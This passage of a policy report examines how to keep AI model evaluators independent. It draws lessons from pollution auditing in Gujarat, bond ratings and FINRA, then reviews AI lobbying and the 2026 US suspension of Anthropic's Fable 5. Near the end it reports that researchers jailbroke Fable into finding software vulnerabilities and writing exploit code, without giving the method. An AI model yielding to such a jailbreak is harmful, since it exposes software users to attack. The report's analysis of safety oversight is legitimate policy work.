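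Results can cluster just under a limit without cheating. Factories might buy just enough equipment to comply, or industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit where most factories already were. The second set of readings ruled out both explanations by showing that the true levels were widely spread. A regulator that saw only the auditors' reports could not have distinguished these explanations from cheating.

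Across eight pollutants, the colleges found about 56 of every 100 readings within the limit under the old rules, and the auditors reported 29 more. Under the new rules this excess fell to about 5, a drop of roughly 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still reporting dust levels just below the limit at 39 percent of factories, while the colleges found such levels at 14 percent.

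In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. An AI licensing body that recruited honest evaluators could still get biased results if the labs decided whether to hire them again.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the pollution itself. Factories under the new rules had cut theirs by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly by reducing water pollution. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped.

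The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The Board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported honestly. Hassabis's voluntary phase might have the same weakness, because a lab could receive an accurate but alarming result and release its model anyway. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has asked for a precise plan for moving from voluntary tests to compulsory ones.

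### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each change separately.

When auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers had also just used each auditor's first-year readings to show how they would score accuracy, so some auditors may have reacted to seeing their scores. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, where they had not expected checks.

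The changes probably depended on each other. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Checks would do less if factories still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Lawmakers who copied only one of these rules for AI should not expect the 80 percent improvement. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, has a rule against result-based pay but none on random assignment or repeat tests.

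The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the factories lost control of both the choice of auditor and the payment. A compulsory charge on all the factories might have worked just as well, provided no factory could change what it paid. That possibility matters a good deal for AI, but nobody tested it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

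The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, according to a tentative estimate that relies mostly on rough figures for the harm pollution does. Honest inspection was cheap in this case because water samples cost little.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these grades, but now the issuer (the company or government borrowing the money) usually does. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P to grade the same bonds.

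In the published version of their study, Jiang and colleagues used Moody's grade for each bond as a benchmark. While investors were paying S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. After issuers began to pay S&P, its grades rose until the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect larger fees or because the borrower was weaker. If S&P had become more optimistic about companies in general, its other grades should have risen too.

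The main doubt about causation is that S&P chose when to switch, and switched only once. It might have changed its staff or methods at about the same time. Comparing the two agencies' grades on the same bonds removes the effect of a recession or boom that both could see, but not the effect of a change inside S&P. Higher grades are also not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict when investors were its customers, because investors who want a higher interest rate may prefer a harsh grade.

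Two other studies, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, reduce this doubt. Strobl and Xia compared grades for the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The grades differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's grades for collateralised debt obligations, which are packages of loans and bonds. The staff who monitored existing grades were more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same source of income, so distance from the client seems to matter too.

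The Progressive Policy Institute concludes that the present system, in which issuers pay for grades, gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the crisis of 2008 and 2009, bonds with lower grades defaulted more often over ten years. This shows that the agencies mostly ranked bonds in the right order. But if an agency raised every grade by two steps, the order would stay the same and buyers of its top-rated bonds would still lose more than they expected. A licence to release an AI model depends on whether the model is safe enough, so an evaluator that ranked five models correctly could still approve three that it should have refused.

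Competition for clients may do more harm than the fee itself. Moody's had been charging issuers for about thirty years when it became a separately listed company in 2000. Employees testified at congressional hearings that the culture changed after the listing, and that managers pushed them to think about revenue and market share. When Moody's and Fitch revised their scales in a way that raised many clients' grades, both earned larger fees and won business from competitors.

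### FINRA as a model

Bond issuers can switch rating agencies, but stockbrokers have no alternative to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can investigate its members, fine them and expel them from the market, and most brokers cannot practically do business without belonging to it, according to the Cato Institute (2026). It charges nearly 3,400 firms fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Its governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within.

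This arrangement took decades to develop. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had less oversight until 1975, when Congress strengthened the Securities and Exchange Commission in response to gaps in the association's performance. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC gained more power to review and change the private body's rules, issue its own rules and enforce federal law directly. A company that proposes a FINRA for AI is therefore proposing, or should be proposing, a private body with a strong public supervisor. The SEC understands brokers but has no comparable experience with AI models, so it would need its own experts to judge whether the private body's tests were any good.

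Even with this supervisor, FINRA has persistent critics. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors, and that whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low, because some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to obey the rules. These complaints have no comparison group, so they can't show whether FINRA would be stricter with public funding.

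*Regulatory Notice 21-34* describes the rule behind FINRA's disputed "restricted" label, which covers firms with far higher counts of customer complaints, disciplinary cases and similar events than others of their size. FINRA can make such a firm lock away a deposit and accept other limits on its business. Since June 2023 it has also been able to put a warning on the firm's page in BrokerCheck, its public database.

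Nine months later, SLCG Economic Consulting searched the records of about 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found no warnings (Rozen 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*). The consultancy judged from public information that at least 13 firms deserved a warning. A FINRA spokesperson said its evaluation of firms "is ongoing" and declined to say whether it had restricted any.

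An innocent explanation is that firms changed their behaviour to avoid the label, in which case the right number of labels might be close to zero. The SEC noted when it reviewed the rule that firms would have a reason to do this. In 2022 FINRA wrote to firms at risk and gave them a single chance to dismiss brokers with bad records within 30 days. A lawyer for brokerages told Rozen that most of his clients had done everything they could to stay well clear of the threshold.

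The count is inconclusive, because dismissed brokers may have moved to other firms. Better evidence would show whether those brokers found new jobs and whether customers of the firms that dismissed them complained less. SLCG is also not neutral, since it often supplies expert witnesses for investors who sue brokers. But FINRA made the question harder to answer than necessary by not publishing a list of restricted firms. Investors have to look up each firm by name, and it took a search of almost 16,000 records to establish that no firms were restricted.

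Severe penalties can also make a regulator hesitate. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA discussed an objection from Cetera, a brokerage group, that the stigma of the label could make a firm more likely to fail. The problem would be worse for an AI licensing body if its only serious penalty was to refuse a model that had cost billions of dollars to build. It would need milder measures, such as a limited release, that it could use without fear of ruining a company.

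In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The history of 1975 supports him. But public inspectors may not do well on their own either. Gujarat turned to private auditors because people thought government inspection had failed.

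Supporters of a FINRA for AI mostly cite speed and expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says the newspaper previously argued for abolishing such bodies as opaque and unaccountable, but it backs one for AI because models change faster than federal agencies usually write rules. Others object on legal grounds. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, Morgan considers FINRA itself unconstitutional.

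### Who pays, and who can dismiss the inspector

The evidence looks different once payment and choice are separated.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | About 29 readings in 100 falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new rules | A pool raised by researchers | Researchers, at random | About 5 in 100 |
| S&P before 1974 | Investors | Investors | Grades lower than Moody's |
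| S&P after 1974 | The bond issuer | The bond issuer | Grades equal to Moody's |
| FINRA | Brokers, through compulsory fees | Nobody; brokers have to join | Disputed, with nothing to compare it with |

In Gujarat and at S&P, who paid the inspector and who chose the inspector changed together. FINRA is the only case in the table where industry pays but cannot choose, which is the combination that several AI plans favour. It is also the only case without a measured result. It is reasonable to infer from the incentives that removing the choice brings most of the benefit, because a company that must pay the same inspector the same amount whatever the inspector finds cannot threaten to pay less or hire someone else.

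Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* makes a good practical case for industry funding, which would let a regulator pay market wages without government salary limits. It also rightly notes that capture is a risk under any scheme, since labs already influence policy through opaque lobbying. But a regulator is easier to influence if it can lose its budget.

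The small number of labs makes this worse. If five labs split the cost of a $200 million body equally, each would pay $40 million. If contributions were voluntary, one lab leaving after a bad result would cut the budget by a fifth. FINRA's average member pays about 0.03 percent of total member payments, though the largest firms pay far more. An AI law could remove the threat by making each lab's charge compulsory and fixing it several years ahead.

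Labs would still control access to their models. Outside evaluators now see models at each company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A lab that resented a strict report could give the evaluator less time with the next model, or none. Even an evaluator that took no money would face this risk, so a rule about fees cannot establish the independence of AI evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a lab uses only internally, so that the lab can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

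They would also divide the work by funding source, so that labs could pay for testing equipment that every evaluator shares but no industry money would go to the people who define what "safe" means. This is stricter than FINRA's arrangement, and it protects that definition, which is the most valuable thing to capture. But it may be hard to staff. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* acknowledges that deep technical expertise is inside the labs. Random assignment doesn't help much here, because an evaluator who has no say in which lab comes next can still hope to work for one of the five later.

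### Repeat tests when the reading is uncertain

The colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor because both measured the same physical quantity at the same pipe. In an AI evaluation, two honest testers can get different results. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times will see no success about 36 percent of the time and may report that the model lacks the ability. If two testers each try 20 times, there is a 46 percent chance that only one of them sees a success, and cutting a tester's pay for that disagreement would penalize the tester for chance.

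More attempts help, since the chance of seeing no success in 200 is far below one in a thousand. But testers may also phrase the task differently or give the model different tools. Nguyen and colleagues describe a field without a settled science of measurement, where uncertainty in the results goes unreported and systems change between tests. A lab could use this to blame every bad result on the method, and a lenient evaluator could use the same excuse.

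A licensing body could still copy part of the Gujarat method by keeping an unaltered copy of each model, fixing the number of attempts in advance, and having a second team repeat a random selection of the tests. It should judge evaluators' honesty on hundreds of individual tests, because a body that reviewed ten models a year and rechecked a fifth of them would have only two cases to judge from.

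Some audits of AI models will soon be compulsory. Illinois has enacted the first requirement for annual outside audits of large models, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. A regulator could use such audits to measure leniency directly, much as researchers did with bonds using S&P's switch. One evaluator picked by the lab and another assigned by the regulator would run the same tests on the same copy of a model, with the same number of attempts. If the evaluator picked by the lab kept reporting less danger across several models, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

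## Interviews and lobbying records on AI companies' influence

AI companies are already trying to influence the people who would create an AI regulator. The evidence comes from interviews with AI policy experts and from the spending reports that lobbyists and campaign committees must file. Both sources show attempts at influence much better than they show whether those attempts worked.

### What seventeen interviews found

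The most detailed interview study is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

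| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 | An example interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose America a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence over academics | 10 | University researchers who need a company's computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding what data a model was trained on |
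| Status | 7 | Executives dismissing outside experts as out of date |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who share its views |

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials discuss and how they see those questions. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. Others worried that the labs' voluntary safety policies would become the template for law. An AI licensing body that needed the labs' help with its first tests would be exposed to both pressures.

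Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three doubted that the labs had this goal yet, because their products were not yet a commercial success. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Both arguments are weaker now that Anthropic has reported two profitable quarters in a row and Moonshot's cheaper model has shown that an established lab has rivals to fear.

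The counts measure what experts notice, which may differ from what works. A think tank researcher sees panel discussions and policy papers but not a phone call between an executive and a senator, so agenda-setting could rank first partly because it happens in public. The researchers also found some interviewees through referrals, and the list they showed interviewees may have prompted some answers.

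Even fully informed experts could disagree about whether capture had occurred. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a policy goes against the public interest. Judging whether it results from industry influence requires knowing what the law would have been without the lobbying. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that AI policy has already been captured.

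Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for 27 kinds of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Attempts to shape public debate were again among the most common, along with avoiding or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. The companies most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape or harms the national interest. The researchers want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But journalists write about misconduct more than about routine compliance, and a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a regulator. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but its count doesn't measure how often they succeed.

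### Lobbyists and campaign money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Their fourth-quarter earnings were 38 percent higher than a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

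The largest companies' lobbying totals are hard to interpret because they cover more than AI. Amazon spent $17.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Alphabet $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that these companies also lobby about taxes, trade, privacy and content moderation.

Anthropic and OpenAI spend less, but a larger share of their spending probably concerns AI rules. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records for the companies at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, so its total for the first half of 2026 exceeded its total for all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)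 lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the topics Anthropic lobbied on. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, where all three bills would place the regulator.

Elections have attracted far more money. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

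Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records and puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is about six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half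 of the year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks' spending also achieved little in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

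But election results are a poor test of influence. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. A donor who supports a candidate in a safe seat may gain the winner's goodwill without changing who wins. Spending against a losing candidate can also frighten others. A state legislator who saw Bores targeted for sponsoring the RAISE Act might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result.

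### What spending records miss

Federal lobbying reports list the issues that lobbyists worked on, but don't have to include the positions they took. An entry such as "AI safety standards" can therefore refer to lobbying for stricter tests or for weaker ones. This gap is serious because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

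Campaign records also don't always show where money went. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money for elections, so those gifts should not appear in the election totals.

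Staff moves leave even less of a public record. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide had become a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This may have been a coincidence, and a former aide may simply know how Congress works. But no spending report would have drawn attention to it. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in government offices that could not otherwise afford them.

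Technical access may be AI companies' most valuable advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the result. If a lab demonstrates an unreleased model to a senator, the senator cannot independently tell whether the demonstration exaggerated or understated the danger. But the lab's explanation may be correct, and Congress would write worse laws without it. Lawmakers could reduce their dependence by having government testers examine the same model before acting on what the lab showed them.

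### Why a leading lab might want a licence

David Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that big labs can absorb the plan's fixed costs but the many companies building small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%.

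The rules could exempt startups. In a post on X, Amodei points to California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He adds that Anthropic has asked for harder tests for frontier models than for others, and for a slowdown that would hold back the most advanced models while competitors catch up. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that the revenue threshold protects them. They might be affected indirectly, for example if the rules led suppliers to raise prices or withdraw a model that a startup had built a product on.

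The exemption addresses most of Sacks's point about small companies, but a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe the full $20 million, about 4 percent of its revenue. Phasing in the requirements would reduce this jump.

Slowing the leaders would also bring them some benefit. Suppose a regulator caps every model at a capability score of 100. The leader is already at the cap, and a challenger at 80 catches up. The leader loses its advantage, as Amodei says, but the challenger cannot overtake it. They then compete on price, reputation and existing customers, where the leader may still be ahead.

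Supporters also argue that the labs' fears are sincere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* dates this work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed and had a market position to protect. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently postponed frontier releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The company gave something up by delaying, so the delays are better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

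*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why labs needed the government's permission to slow down. Amodei answers that only a law can make every lab comply. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to less cautious rivals. But companies that want to restrict competition need a law for much the same reason, because any member of a voluntary cartel can profit by breaking the agreement. Asking for a binding rule is therefore consistent with both caution and a wish to restrict competition.

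Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A sincere executive could still write tests that suit Anthropic's models, perhaps without noticing.

The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in AI startups. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture that serve the accuser's business are sincere, and cite that firm as one example. Some executives may also want a regulator mainly to escape unpredictable treatment by the White House. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had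 proposed.

### When influence keeps the rules weak

Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about weak regulation rather than an oppressive licence. Leading the Future's money fits that worry better than it fits Sacks's. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

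OpenAI's leaders are hard to place on either side. On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. But Brockman is a major donor to a network that wants light regulation. These positions can be reconciled if Brockman wants one strict federal limit and few other rules, if he became more worried during the year, or if it is easier to endorse a distant limit than to accept a test now.

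The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework for regulating frontier AI specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors. If Congress enacted preemption first, states could lose their powers before a federal regulator had a working test. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were ready.

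The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Opponents of regulation may have won, but Congress is often slow even when no one is obstructing it. The labs may also have less influence than one would expect from their budgets. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington.

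### What to look for in the text of a law

A law's wording is better evidence than its supporters' motives. Its provisions would help to distinguish between an attempt to exclude rivals, a response to danger, and rules that lobbying has weakened.

| Provision | Excluding rivals | Responding to danger | Weakening the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Covers companies far behind the frontier | Follows what models can do, with regular updates | Sits above every model in use |
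| Fees | The same large sum for everyone | Rise with revenue | Labs can renegotiate or withhold them |
| Exemptions | Established labs skip tests that newcomers must take | Small developers, unless their models become dangerous | Internal use, or anything a lab calls an update |
| Open-weight models | Banned or burdened whatever they can do | Same tests as closed models of similar ability | No rules at any level of ability |
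| Tests | Leading labs build them around their own methods | People independent of the labs write them, with technical advice | Each lab tests itself |

Thresholds can be set too low or too high. A 2023 executive order and a set of voluntary commitments used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. This was just above the level of the largest model then in use, so, as the AI Now Institute pointed out, it covered nothing already on the market. The choice may have been an honest attempt to regulate only future dangers, but it would also have suited a lab seeking to avoid regulation.

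The institute warns about the fees that companies pay the Food and Drug Administration. By one estimate, they fund 65 percent of the agency's work. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines. Such reports can expose needless delay, but they also encourage an agency to put speed first.

The labs' published proposals handle exemptions fairly well but are less reassuring about who writes the tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators, but would have governments and industry develop them together, including by setting their standards. A law could let the labs comment publicly on draft standards but, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, leave the final decision to people the labs don't pay.

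Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because fairness to small developers can conflict with safety. Amodei wants to leave room for these models and test them as they approach the frontier. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A rule based on a model's abilities would cover a dangerous model from a company with little revenue, but it would also remove part of the exemption that supporters use to answer the charge of capture.

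## The US government's reviews of AI models in 2026

Despite having lobbyists, Anthropic and OpenAI spent part of the summer of 2026 waiting for the government's permission to offer their newest models. There was no licensing law, so officials improvised a system from an executive order, export-control law and private requests. The officials' decisions are the only direct evidence so far of how the American government uses power over the release of frontier models.

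### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. By June about 200 organisations had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The announcement alarmed the Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI developers alone. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

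A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump postponed the order and on June 2 signed a version that allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the shorter period the industry's latest victory. The labs could apparently still influence a rule while officials were writing it.

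Taking part was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A lab could ask whether its model was covered but could not check the answer. Officials had until August 1 to design the framework for these reviews, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

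### Eighteen days offline

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

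The letter contained no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

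Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed a product for doing something its competitors' products could also do. But Anthropic had a stake in the findings, and the Commerce Department published no results of its own.

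Lutnick relied on two export-control powers, one over emerging technologies and the other over items that might help a foreign military's intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers were surprised. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies, in three opinions since 2009, that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

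The order relied on export controls, which apply to foreigners, even though a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have left American hackers with access while locking out some of the engineers who could fix the problem.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office released. They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would make that decision. An applicant for an ordinary licence would expect to know all of this before applying.

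Anthropic negotiated in private through its co-founder Tom Brown, who met Lutnick. Amodei kept in the background, which helped to reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

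By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research. Each promise has a sensible security purpose, but Anthropic made them while its two best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider can't tell which promises made Fable safer and which were concessions to get it back on the market.

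### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the preview.

No order required OpenAI to wait, but it had a strong reason to agree. Suppose a new model earns a lab $50 million a week. A two-week delay at the government's request would cost $100 million, and a ten-week ban would cost $500 million. Refusing would make financial sense only if the lab thought the chance of a ban was below 20 percent. Without a published standard, OpenAI could not estimate that chance from its own test results. It had to guess, and its best evidence was what had happened to Anthropic two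 weeks earlier.

At a House hearing in July, Rep. Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said the rules did not require such a review.

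The voluntary framework was supposed to settle how future reviews would work. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, so the five senators who complained of opaque standards that month could not read the rules they were asking about.

| Step | Standard | Evidence and reasons | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Classified | General security reasons | Up to 30 days for a review | Developers could decline to take part |
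| June 12 letter | None published | Verbal evidence to Anthropic, no details in the letter | About 90 minutes to comply, none for restoring access | No ordinary court review |
| GPT-5.6 preview | None published | OpenAI disclosed the request but no finding against its model | "The coming weeks" | Nothing to appeal, because OpenAI agreed |
| August framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

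Anthropic had little chance of an ordinary appeal because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on court review. Without that exemption, Anthropic could have asked a judge whether Lutnick's reasons were arbitrary. Someone affected can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers, and one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued partly on that ground. Even if a lawsuit had succeeded, Fable would probably have been back on sale by the time a court had heard both sides.

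### The government's case

The danger was real. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the public record gave some factual support to the fear that foreign military intelligence services would misuse the models.

Officials also had grounds for acting quickly. Fable was already available to the public, and a working jailbreak can spread online within hours, while writing a regulation usually takes months. They had reasons for secrecy too, because publishing the technique would have taught it to attackers, and secret tests are harder for a lab to game.

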